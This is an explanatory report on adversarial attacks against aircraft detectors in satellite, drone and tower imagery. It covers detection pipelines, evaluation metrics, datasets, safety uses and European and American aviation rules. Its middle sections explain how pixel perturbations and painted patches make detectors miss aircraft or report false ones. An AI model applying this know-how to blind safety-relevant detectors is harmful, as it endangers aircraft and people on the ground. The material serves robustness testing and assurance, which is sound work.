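# Adversarial Robustness of Aircraft Detectors in Aerial and Satellite Imagery, and Its Assurance for Aviation Safety

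## How aircraft are detected from above and what an adversarial input is

An aircraft detector is a program that takes an image captured from above, by a satellite, a drone or an elevated camera, and lists the aircraft in it, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, whose millions of parameters (adjustable numbers) are set by training on hand-labelled images. They do well on ordinary images but can fail badly on images that someone has altered to make them fail, sometimes in ways a person would hardly notice. Adversarial robustness is a detector's resistance to such alterations. It affects safety when an aviation function, such as checking that a runway is clear, relies on the detector's list.

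### From one image to a list of aircraft

The supplier of a satellite image processes its pixels before the image reaches any detection network. In the WorldView-3 imagery released for aircraft detection with *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020), the sensor records overall brightness at 0.31 to 0.39 metres per pixel but separate colour bands only at 1.24 to 1.56 metres. Pan-sharpening merges the two into a colour image at the finer spacing, and further steps correct for the atmosphere and the terrain.

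Those lengths are ground sample distances (GSD), the length on the ground that one pixel covers. A Boeing 737 has a wingspan of about 36 metres, which spans about 120 pixels at a GSD of 0.3 metres and 45 pixels at 0.8 metres. A car at 0.3 metres covers only about 13 by 7 pixels, according to *A Comparison of Super-Resolution and Nearest Neighbors Interpolation Applied to Object Detection* (2019). GSD also limits an attacker, because the sensor averages away any painted detail much finer than a pixel. Viewing angle matters too. The nadir is the point directly beneath the sensor, and a near-nadir image is taken from almost straight above the scene. The RarePlanes scenes range from 3.2 to 29.6 degrees off nadir.

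A full scene is too big for a graphics processor's memory, and shrinking it would lose detail. Ding, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Object Detection in Aerial Images*, worked with some scenes of about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels. They cut their images into 1,024-pixel squares at steps of 824 pixels, so neighbouring tiles overlap by 200 pixels and one such scene produces roughly 1,200 tiles. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the overlap is 60 metres wide. That is enough for any narrow-body airliner to appear whole in at least one tile, but not quite enough to guarantee this for the largest wide-bodies. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018), in *xView*, used 300-pixel tiles with no overlap and cropped the labels at the edges, so a few large objects reached their detector in pieces.

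For each tile, the network produces candidate boxes, usually far more than there are aircraft. Each candidate has coordinates and a score for each class ("plane", "helicopter" and so on). In many designs it also has an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object of any class. These designs typically multiply the two scores, so an objectness of 0.9 and a plane score of 0.95 give a confidence of about 0.86. Many newer designs have no separate objectness score, so it is worth checking whether a detector has one before applying a published attack that works by lowering it.

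Detectors often produce several candidate boxes for the same aircraft. To remove the extras, most pipelines compute the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two 100-pixel squares, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. Ding and colleagues map the boxes from each tile back to scene coordinates before running NMS, with a limit of 0.3 for upright boxes and 0.1 for rotated ones. This also removes duplicate boxes for aircraft detected in two overlapping tiles.

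The last step is to apply a confidence threshold. The operator picks a number, say 0.5, and the pipeline drops every box that scores below it and lists the rest as aircraft. An attack therefore only has to lower one score from 0.6 to 0.4 to remove an aircraft from the list.

Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and adjusts each one. A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO family, predicts boxes and classes across the whole tile in a single pass. Transformer detectors, which descend from DETR (2020), start from a limited number of slots called queries. Training matches each labelled object to exactly one query, so these detectors need no NMS. *YOLO26* (2025) describes a one-stage detector that also does without NMS. A tester should find out whether the installed detector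 uses NMS, because an attack that works by confusing NMS won't work on a detector without it.

Boxes are either upright, with sides parallel to the image edges, or rotated to follow the object. When aircraft are parked close together at an angle, their upright boxes overlap heavily, and NMS may delete a real aircraft's box as a duplicate. Mixing the two conventions can also make an accurate detection count as wrong. If an aircraft is a thin cross, 40 metres long and 40 metres wide, parked at 45 degrees to the image edges, the tightest upright box around it has sides of about 28 metres. An upright box drawn around its rotated box has sides of about 57 metres and four times the area, so the IoU between the two upright boxes is only 0.25. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *LEVIRDet* when they merged older datasets into a new one of 2.56 million boxes. They had to correct the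 geometry of 422,634 boxes, mainly because the original labels followed a different box style.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Evaluators score a detector by comparing its detections with aircraft that people have labelled. A detection is a hit if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled aircraft reaches a set threshold, usually 0.5. A second box on the same aircraft or a box on anything else is a false alarm, and an aircraft with no matching box is a miss. Precision is the share of detections that are hits, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector found.

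Suppose an apron holds ten aircraft and the detector returns ten boxes. When the boxes are ranked by confidence, the seventh and ninth are false alarms (a baggage shed, for example) and the other eight are hits. The detector has missed two aircraft, so precision and recall are both 80%. Raising the confidence threshold to keep only the top six boxes increases precision to 100% but lowers recall to 60%.

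Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class over all thresholds. It is the area under the precision–recall curve. In the example, each detected aircraft adds 0.1 to recall and the two missed aircraft add nothing, so AP is 0.1 × (6 × 1 + 7/8 + 8/10), or about 0.77. AP50 is AP at an IoU limit of 0.5, AP75 is AP at 0.75, and AP50–95 is the average over limits from 0.5 to 0.95. mAP is the mean of AP over classes.

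Average precision (AP) depends only on the order of the detection scores, which is a weakness in attack tests. If an attack halved every score in the test set, AP would not change, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would report almost no aircraft. Robustness results therefore need to include recall and false alarms at the threshold the system will use, alongside AP.

### The public datasets

Most of the published experiments draw on a handful of labelled collections.

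| Dataset | Contents | Resolution | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 images; 23,930 planes among 1.79 million objects | GSD 0.1 to 4.5 m where known | Rotated boxes, 18 classes |
| RSOD | 976 images, 6,950 objects | Google Earth images about 1,000 pixels wide | Upright boxes, 4 classes |
| xView | About 1 million objects over 1,400 km² | GSD 0.3 m | Upright boxes, 60 classes, several of them aircraft |
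| RarePlanes | 14,707 real aircraft in 253 scenes | GSD 0.31 to 0.39 m | Nose, wingtips and tail; role, wings, engines |
| MAR20 | Military aircraft | — | 20 types |

*DOTA* (2017) introduced the DOTA dataset with 2,806 images and 15 categories. The dataset has since grown, but many papers still test on the first version. *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026) lists all the aircraft types in MAR20, which include the Su-35 fighter and the KC-10 tanker. RarePlanes contains about 630,000 computer-generated aircraft in addition to real ones.

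Each dataset also limits what a test on it can show. The RarePlanes tiles that Shermeyer and colleagues used for training and testing all contain at least one aircraft, so results on them give little indication of how often a detector raises false alarms over empty ground. Real scenes are mostly empty ground. In DOTA-v2.0, labelled objects fill 0.3% of the area in images from the Chinese satellites Gaofen-2 and Jilin-1, compared with 3.7% in the hand-picked Google Earth images. A detector's performance also depends on the resolution of its training images. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) predicts that a model trained on xView will excel from very high altitudes and probably do poorly at closer range.

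### How well detectors do when nobody interferes

Finding aircraft in clean images is nearly a solved problem when the test images resemble the training images. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *RiO-DETRv2*, compared current real-time detectors on DOTA-v1.0 and reported AP50 scores for planes between 85.6 and 89.7. Model size made little difference, as the smallest YOLO26 model (2.5 million parameters) and the largest (57.6 million) both scored 89.7. Scores are higher still on HRPlanesV2, a satellite collection in which 62% of the civil aircraft fill less than 1% of the image. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) counts 30,874 boxes in that collection. Yang and colleagues measured an AP50 of 98.6 there for YOLOv12x, a recent one-stage detector, but its AP50–95 was 78.5, so its boxes are less exact than the AP50 suggests.

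Scores for the same detector vary between papers partly because test protocols differ. The developers of YOLO26 report an AP50–95 of 56.7, averaged over all classes, for its largest model on DOTA-v1.0, while Hu and colleagues got 54.0 for the same model. If one paper's attacked score is two or three points below another paper's clean score, the difference may therefore come entirely from the protocol, so the clean and attacked runs have to use the same set-up.

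Detectors lose far more accuracy on images from an unfamiliar dataset. Yang and colleagues trained copies of one modern transformer detector on different datasets and tested them on RarePlanes, choosing the most favourable threshold for each. The copy trained on DIOR, a general dataset of 20 categories, reached an mAP of 51.6, while the copies trained on xView and DOTA reached 29.6 and 15.6. For comparison, the plain Faster R-CNN that Shermeyer and colleagues trained on RarePlanes in 2020 scored 73.3 on that dataset's test tiles. Some of the DOTA copy's shortfall probably comes from the clash of box conventions described above rather than from missed aircraft. Even so, a detector that has not been trained on the operator's own imagery will initially be much less accurate on it than its benchmark score implies.

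LEVIRDetNet, the detector that Yang and colleagues trained on their merged dataset, generalized better. On RarePlanes, at a threshold of 0.5, it had a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 89.3%. That is a strong result for a dataset it had never trained on, but the detector still missed about one aircraft in nine without any attack, so any drop in recall under attack would start from 89.3%.

Identifying an aircraft's type is much harder than detecting the aircraft. *Balanced Hierarchical Contrastive Learning with Decoupled Queries for Fine-grained Object Detection* (2025) compares nine detectors on FAIR1M-v2.0, a dataset with type labels. AP was between 82 and 86 for the large, four-engine Boeing 747, between 33 and 42 for the 737, and at most 25 for the 777. A safety function that needs an aircraft's type, and not only its presence, can therefore tolerate little further loss of accuracy.

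High scores on small test sets warrant caution. Abbasi, Jamuna and colleagues (2026), in *Aircraft Detection in Satellite Imagery using Deep Learning Object Detectors*, report 97% precision and 85% recall for a YOLOv11 detector, but their test set has only 20 images, so a single difficult image of an airport apron could change both scores.

### What counts as an adversarial input

An adversarial input is an image, or a scene that will be photographed, deliberately changed to make a detector err. (Most of the machine-learning literature says "adversarial example".) Fog and blur can cause the same errors, but they are not adversarial because nobody introduced them for that purpose. *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection* (Mei, Lian and colleagues, 2023) sorts attacks on remote sensing by whether they occur before or after the image is captured.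 A digital attack changes pixel values after capture, which requires access to the image data. A physical attack changes the scene itself, with paint or printed sheets for example, and works only if the change survives the camera and the processing.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain how a change too small to see can alter a model's output. Suppose the score of a box is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are pixel values between 0 and 1 and the w's are weights from training. An attacker can lower the score by changing every pixel by a tiny amount ε, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score then falls by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This drop grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

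As an example with invented but plausible numbers, suppose an aircraft crop is 100 by 100 pixels in three colours, so n = 30,000 values. Let m be 0.01 and ε be 1/255, a single step in an ordinary 8-bit image. The score s then falls by 1.18. If the detector converts s into a confidence with the usual logistic function, a box at 0.70 drops to 0.42 and is removed from the list of detections. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel because as many raise the score as lower it. Their typical effect is about εm√n, which here is less than 0.007.

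Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same method to them by replacing the weights with the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to each pixel. Steps of 0.007 per pixel changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. Near-linearity may not be the reason the attack works. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption and found networks to be more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones, the opposite of what we would expect if near-linearity were the cause. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews other explanations, including that networks rely on features that predict the label but break easily. The weighted sum is probably only a good intuition for why many small changes can matter.

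An adversarial patch is a bounded pattern that an attacker computes against a detector and places on or near an object. It covers few pixels but can change them as much as ink or paint allows. In the toy example, a 20-by-20-pixel patch contains 1,200 values. Changing each by 0.5 in the harmful direction shifts the score by 6, which is five times the effect of the invisible change, even though the patch covers only 4% of the crop.

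An adversarial patch on a wing also hides the wing, which can itself prevent detection. Experiments cannot separate this effect from that of the pattern without a control patch, so careful ones include an unoptimised pattern of the same size in the same position. If a detector stops detecting 40% of the aircraft under the adversarial patch and 35% under the control, the optimised pattern accounts for five percentage points and covering the wing accounts for the other 35.

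Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the detector's parameters. Without that knowledge, the attacker can mount a black-box attack by querying the detector and learning from its outputs, or by computing the attack on a substitute detector and hoping that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Defenders know their own detector's parameters, so they can always test it against white-box attacks, which are usually the hardest to withstand.

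Czaja, Fendley and colleagues believed they were the first to study adversarial attacks on visible-light satellite images, in *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018). They attacked a classifier that assigns a whole image to one of 63 kinds of land use, rather than a detector that draws boxes around aircraft, and they added their patches digitally. To account for physical conditions, they used each image's GSD to scale the patch to a constant size on the ground, and they required a single patch to work across repeated satellite passes despite changes in season and light. By 2024 the field had grown enough for Chen and Chu, in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (2024), to survey digital and physical attacks on detectors separately for optical, infrared and radar images.

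## Deciding which errors are dangerous and which aviation rules apply

An adversarial input that hides a parked aircraft could lead to a collision in one system and a wrong aircraft count in another. The danger depends on what people do with the detector's output, although Chen and Chu call all aerial detection safety-critical. A tester therefore needs to start by writing down the detector's function. "Detects aircraft in overhead images" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "In daylight, with at least 5 km visibility, detect any aircraft on runway 27 from the tower camera and warn the runway controller within two seconds." This specifies the place, the viewpoint, the deadline and the person who acts, as well as the conditions in which the system has to work, which aviation engineers call its operational design domain.

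### What a miss, a false aircraft or a wrong type would do

The main uses, real and proposed, differ a lot in how much time they leave and which error hurts most.

| Use and viewpoint | Time available; who acts | Harm from a miss | Harm from a false aircraft | Harm from a wrong type | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway watch from a tower or mast, at a slant | Seconds; controller | Two aircraft on one runway | Needless go-around, loss of trust | Usually small, since the flight plan gives the type | Camera towers in service; automatic detection mainly on trial |
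| Apron watch from masts or drones, at a slant or from above | Seconds to minutes; apron staff | A vehicle or aircraft moves into an occupied space | Delay | An aircraft goes to a stand too narrow for it | Turnaround cameras in service; drone-based safety monitoring in research |
| Airfield monitoring by satellite, near-nadir to about 30 degrees off | Hours to days; analyst | Activity looks lower than it is | Activity looks higher than it is | Civil aircraft taken for military, or the reverse | In service |
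| Search for a missing aircraft, from the air or by satellite | Hours to days; search coordinator | Crews skip the area where survivors are | Wasted flights | Small | People search images routinely; automatic detection mostly research |
| Detecting other aircraft in flight, roughly level | About 15 seconds; pilot or autopilot | Mid-air collision | Needless manoeuvre | Wrong estimate of distance | In certification |
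| Finding a runway for landing, from ahead and above | Tens of seconds; pilot or autopilot | Runway not found, so a go-around | Landing on a taxiway or road | Landing on the wrong runway | Flight-tested research |

Runway monitoring is the most urgent of the ground-based uses. At Tokyo's Haneda airport on 2 January 2024, a Japan Airlines A350 landed on a runway where a Coast Guard Dash 8 had been standing for about 40 seconds, and five people on the smaller aircraft died. The airport had a display, fed by ordinary surveillance sensors, that highlighted an occupied runway when another aircraft was approaching. The display worked that evening, but the controller did not notice it. A camera-based detector would capture dozens of frames in 40 seconds, but a correct detection can prevent a collision only if someone sees the warning and acts on it.

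False alarms make controllers less likely to act on a real warning. A camera that takes one frame per second takes 86,400 a day. If the detector reports a false aircraft on the runway in one frame out of 10,000, and each one triggers a warning, the controller gets eight or nine false warnings a day and will soon discount them. An attacker could therefore disrupt an airport with false aircraft alone, and a test that only measures misses would not reveal the problem.

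Controllers have worked from camera images since 2015, when Örnsköldsvik in Sweden became the first airport with a remote tower. Automatic detection came later, mostly as an aid. In 2019 NATS, the British air navigation provider, began a non-operational trial at Heathrow in which software analysed camera images and alerted controllers when an arriving aircraft had left the runway. The software is intended for times when low cloud hides the runway from the tower. On aprons, airports already use commercial cameras that log when the fuel truck arrives or the doors open. An error in these logs may waste minutes but does not endanger lives, unless someone starts using the same output to decide whether a stand is empty. This kind of change in use is common, which is a good reason to write down what the system must not be used for.

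Monitoring by drone is at an earlier stage. *Multi-Partner Project* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardAI, a European research project that runs until September 2027. In one of its three use cases, drones monitor critical infrastructure while an attacker places adversarial patches in the scene or tampers with the video. The project plans to measure the time from detecting an attack to countering it, the share of attacks that the defences stop, and false positives and false negatives. These measures are sensible, but the drone trials had produced no results when the paper appeared, and the planned scenes are populated areas, not aprons.

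Pilots have very little time to react when a system detects another aircraft from the cockpit. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each approach one another at about 123 metres per second, so a detection at 2 km leaves 16 seconds. American guidance for pilots allows about 12.5 seconds for a person to see another aircraft, recognise the danger and get out of its way. Misidentifying the aircraft type can also matter if the system estimates distance from apparent size. If the detector mistakes a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan for an airliner with a 36-metre wingspan, it will place an aircraft 2 km away at 6.5 km. Cockpit traffic detection is also the use closest to approval. Guillaume Soudain, who manages the AI programme at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), said that an AI-based traffic detection system could receive its certificate early in 2026, according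 to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. That was a forecast, so a buyer should ask to see the certificate and its conditions.

During landing, mistaking a taxiway for a runway is usually far more dangerous than failing to detect the runway, because a pilot who has no detection can go around. An Air Canada crew made this mistake themselves at San Francisco one night in July 2017. They lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting and descended to about 60 feet above the ground before climbing away. A detector's false detection could lead to a similar approach. Airbus completed a programme of camera-guided automatic take-offs and landings with a test aircraft in 2020, but airliners that land automatically today rely on radio guidance.

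A detector used to search for missing aircraft needs nearly the opposite settings from one used to monitor runways. A false alarm takes a minute of an analyst's time or diverts a crew, while a miss may lead the coordinator to rule out the area where the survivors are. A low confidence threshold therefore makes sense. Few people have a motive to sabotage a search, so I expect ordinary failures to matter more than adversarial ones, especially because a detector trained on intact, parked aircraft has had few examples of wreckage to learn from.

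### Why satellites can't guard a runway

A low-orbit satellite passes over an airport within minutes. Maxar, now called Vantor, has advertised up to 15 images a day of some places from its highest-resolution satellites. If evenly spaced, those images would be 96 minutes apart, and an aircraft that spends 50 seconds on a runway would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in any of them. The real odds are lower because optical satellites capture little at night or through cloud. Each image also takes time to reach the ground and pass through the detector.

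This rules out satellites for most minute-by-minute safety functions, including runway warnings and collision avoidance. They can still support slower decisions. An airline might check whether fighters have moved to an airport it serves near a conflict, and an authority might check whether a remote airstrip is in use. In both cases an analyst normally has hours to compare the detector's output with other information.

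The largest public example from 2026 is military. MizarVision, a Shanghai company, posted satellite images of American forces around the Middle East in the days before and after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February. FlightGlobal reported that the company operates no satellites of its own and uses AI and other tools to scan commercial imagery quickly. On 27 February, MizarVision reported seven F-22 fighters on the tarmac at Ovda air base in Israel and four more on the runway. Its posts also covered seven E-3 radar aircraft and two E-11 communications aircraft at Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia, and tankers and transports on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean.

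Iran later struck several of the places MizarVision had shown, though FlightGlobal could not establish whether Iran had used the images. The source of the images is also unclear. A Chinese research group said most of them were American and European, and Vantor denied selling to any Chinese entity. MizarVision's posts do not show how often its software is wrong or how much its analysts correct before publication, so they are evidence of wide use but not of accuracy.

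The case does show how much an aircraft's type can matter, since seven E-3s are a large part of a scarce fleet, while seven airliners of similar size would be insignificant. Detectors are much worse at telling types apart than at finding aircraft, as the FAIR1M-v2.0 results showed. The case also shows that an air force has a motive to deceive satellite detectors. It gains from hiding its aircraft or displaying false ones, and it has the money and the access to its own aprons to try. An airport operator counting its own parked airliners faces no such opponent.

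### Three misses in a row

Developers of video systems often count on repetition to make up for a detector's misses. Suppose a detector on a tower camera misses 5% of aircraft in each frame, and the software drops an aircraft from the display only after three missed frames running. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing three given frames is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. (Over a full minute at one frame per second, a run of three has 58 places to start, so the chance of at least one such run is about 0.7%.)

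The probability falls very quickly as the run gets longer. With seven frames it is below one in a billion, the same figure that guidance for large aeroplanes sets per flight hour for catastrophic failures. A mediocre detector thus appears to meet aviation's strictest standard within seven seconds, which is a good reason to doubt the assumption.

An adversarial patch can violate the assumption that a miss in one frame has no bearing on the next. If a patch on a wing defeats the detector in the first frame, it will probably do so in the second and third, because the camera, the aircraft and the patch have hardly changed. In the worst case, the chance of missing the aircraft in three consecutive frames, or even a hundred, equals the chance of missing it in one.

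Average miss rates can conceal this almost completely. Suppose one aircraft in 100 carries something that makes the detector fail in every frame, while the detector still misses each of the other 99 in 5% of frames, independently. The overall miss rate per frame rises only from 5% to 5.95%, which a tester might easily attribute to a slightly harder set of images. But the chance of three misses in a row rises from 0.000125 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.0101, which is 81 times higher. A simple check is to measure the share of misses that are followed by another miss. It is 5% in the original case, where all misses are independent, and 21% in this example.

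Real detectors' misses are probably correlated even without an attack, because low sun, an unusual paint scheme or a building in front of the tail will also last from one frame to the next. Frames taken a 25th of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so a detector that misses an aircraft in one will probably miss it in the next.

In an attack, the "one in 100" failure no longer happens by chance, because whoever prepared the pattern also chose the aircraft and the day. Multiplying a low average failure rate by the number of flights is then a poor guide to the risk. It is better to state separately how plausible an attack is and how often the system fails when one happens.

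Movement may help the defender. As an aircraft taxis and turns, the angle and light change, and a pattern that worked at one position may stop working at another. The true figure for a physical attack therefore probably lies between the calculation that assumes independent errors and the worst case, and only tests on whole sequences can show where. Testers should score complete encounters, from the aircraft's first appearance to its last, and record the longest unbroken run of misses in each. They should do the same for false detections, because a rule that requires three consecutive detections won't filter out a pattern painted on a taxiway if the detector reports it as an aircraft in every frame. A second type of sensor can restore some independence, provided that the same pattern does not affect both.

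### EASA's guidance and its unfinished rules

No aviation rule in Europe or the United States yet sets a passing threshold for resistance to adversarial inputs. Europe's proposals are more detailed, and most come from EASA, which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the European Union.

The main guidance in use is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It is not law, but it shows applicants what the agency expects. It covers robustness and deliberate attack under separate headings. Under learning assurance, the applicant has to show that the trained model is stable (a small change in the input does not cause a large change in the output) and that it still works in adverse conditions across its operational design domain. Under information security, the applicant has to identify threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety,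 reduce them, and verify that the protection works. An adversarial patch is relevant under both headings, so a company that gives each heading to a different team could test for patches twice or not at all.

The amount of evidence an applicant needs depends partly on how much the system does by itself. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, sorts applications into four levels. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information with no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems act or decide automatically while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human involvement in real time. A camera system that alerts a controller to an occupied runway would be Level 1. If it also switched on the red lights that stop traffic from entering the runway, and the controller could overrule it, it would be Level 2.

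EASA published its proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set out general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define each system's operational domain, show that their training and test data represent it, verify performance and robustness, and keep monitoring the system in service. EASA would initially cap how critical an AI system's function may be, and it would not let a system keep learning during operations. A detector's parameters would therefore stay fixed until its developer released a new version through a controlled process. This helps robustness testers because their results apply only to the version tested.

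The proposal is not yet law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of 10 September EASA had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular fields of aviation. This second proposal matters a good deal for cameras at airports, because the first does not by itself change the rules for aerodromes. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for the whole task, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, including those on aerodromes, air traffic management, ground equipment and information security, as well as a future framework for safety-related aerodrome equipment.

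In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and AI built from explicit symbols and rules. An ordinary aircraft detector that assists a controller already falls within the scope of Issue 2, so its developer has little reason to wait for Issue 3.

In the Asia-Pacific paper, EASA argues that an AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This principle could matter more to a monitoring service than any of EASA's technical objectives, but EASA wrote it for tools that approved aviation organisations use, and it is easy to stretch too far. A person who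 glances at the boxes a detector has drawn checks for false aircraft but not for misses. To check independently for misses, the person has to look at the image without the boxes or use another source.

### The industry standard and the American roadmap

Regulators usually leave engineering detail to industry standards. For machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have worked since 2019 on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. It describes a development process for safety-related products that contain machine learning, on aircraft and on the ground. The process runs from the operational design domain through the data and the model to the finished software, with verification at each stage. The first edition covers models that are trained before they enter service and then stay fixed, which include nearly all aircraft detectors.

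The standard was still in draft in 2025. Anyone whose contract cites it should check which edition applies, because complying with a draft is not the same as complying with a published standard that a regulator has accepted. It is also a process standard, so it can require a developer to plan robustness tests, run them and explain the results, but it does not list the attacks to test or set a maximum success rate for them. The developer and the authority have to agree on those.

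The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's own work that places no duties on developers. It treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as different assurance problems. Its approach is incremental, beginning with lower-risk uses, and relies on existing safety requirements and industry standards such as the one above. It contains no test for adversarial inputs. In July 2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* described both the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance.

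The FAA and EASA may end up with similar rules. The FAA, Boeing and Thales took part in the group that helped EASA prepare its 2025 proposal, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. For now, though, an American developer has to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project.

### Information-security rules

A joint security standard, published in 2014 as ED-202A in Europe and DO-326A in the United States, sets out a security process for aircraft certification. The applicant identifies who might interfere with a system and how, judges the effect on safety, adds protection and shows that it works. A companion document, ED-203A/DO-356A, describes the methods.

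These documents deal with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction". In EASA's guidance, the term includes malware and forged data but excludes physical attacks. The process clearly applies to a digital attack in which an intruder alters the pixels on their way from an aircraft's camera to its detector. But a security engineer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't cover a printed sheet laid beside a runway, because the camera records the sheet faithfully and nobody has gained access to anything. I think that reading goes against the documents' intent, since the effect on the detector is the same, but the text allows it.

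The standards also apply only to aircraft and their equipment, not to a camera on a mast. EUROCAE's separate security standard for air traffic management ground systems, ED-205A, is better suited to a tower's camera system.

Most European aviation organisations are already bound by Part-IS, a set of rules that governs how an organisation manages information security, not how a product performs. Jones Day's *Civil Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that an organisation must find, assess and reduce information-security risks that could affect safety. It must also be able to detect and recover from incidents, and report certain incidents and vulnerabilities to its authority. The rules also cover risks from suppliers. They have applied to aerodrome operators, apron management services and design and production organisations since 16 October 2025, and to air navigation providers and airlines,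 among others, since 22 February 2026.

In practice, Part-IS may be the first binding reason for a European airport to ask its supplier for adversarial test results, years before EASA's AI rules take effect. Part-IS does not mention a success rate for patches or any other measure of a detector's robustness. But if an airport relies on a detector to tell staff that a stand is empty, it is hard to see how the airport could claim to have assessed the security risks to safety without asking what happens when somebody tampers with the images.

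### Article 15 of the AI Act and the exception for aviation

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals with adversarial inputs by name. Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems and separates accidents from attacks much as the EASA concept paper does. One paragraph requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and another requires them to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses to alter their behaviour. To meet the second requirement, developers must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

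Phrases such as "where appropriate" give testers little to measure against. European standards bodies are meant to supply the detail. According to the scope published by iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, a draft on the cybersecurity of AI systems, covers organisational and technical measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the German edition of the draft to 15 May 2026. Even a finished version will probably contain little about aircraft seen from above, because it has to apply to every kind of high-risk system.

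Article 15 does not apply directly to aviation products. The AI Act has two lists of products already covered by other European safety laws. It applies in full to those on the first list, such as toys and medical devices. Civil aviation is on the second, where the Act mostly relies on each sector's own law to introduce the AI requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains. Article 108 of the AI Act therefore amended aviation's sector law, Regulation 2018/1139 (the Basic Regulation). The amendment requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including those of Article 15, into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components for airworthiness, air traffic management or drones.

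*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, part of the 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus, added the same paragraph to seven more articles of the Basic Regulation, while aviation kept its own authorities and procedures for assessing conformity. "Taken into account" is weaker than "apply", so EASA is free to put Article 15 into aviation terms, which its 2025 proposal attempts to do.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk obligations. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other safety laws. The second date has little direct effect on aviation, because aviation developers' duties will come from the sector's own rules, which have no fixed start date yet.

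### Which rules reach a service that isn't aircraft equipment

Most overhead aircraft detectors will never run on a certified aircraft. Whether any aviation rule applies to them depends mainly on who uses their output.

If an airport installs cameras to warn apron staff about occupied stands, the cameras need no aircraft certificate and ED-202A does not apply. But the airport is a regulated organisation, so it must assess the safety of significant changes to its operations under the existing aerodrome rules and manage information-security risks under Part-IS. If the cameras serve air traffic controllers instead, the air navigation provider has similar duties. The equipment may then also fall under the 2023 European rules on the conformity of air traffic management equipment, which are among those EASA plans to amend for AI.

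A company might detect aircraft in satellite images and sell the counts to an airline, which uses them to judge whether an airport near a conflict is safe to serve. Part-IS does not bind the company, because it is not an aviation organisation, but it does bind the airline, which has to consider the risks that its suppliers bring. Any demand for robustness tests would therefore reach the company through its contract with the airline. The AI Act probably adds little. Its Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, but the text adopted in 2024 lists road traffic and not air traffic. A satellite count that only informs an analyst would also be hard to describe as a safety component.

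None of these rules apply to a service like MizarVision's. Aviation safety rules do not cover publishing intelligence about parked aircraft, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. People who rely on such a service have only their own tests to judge it by.

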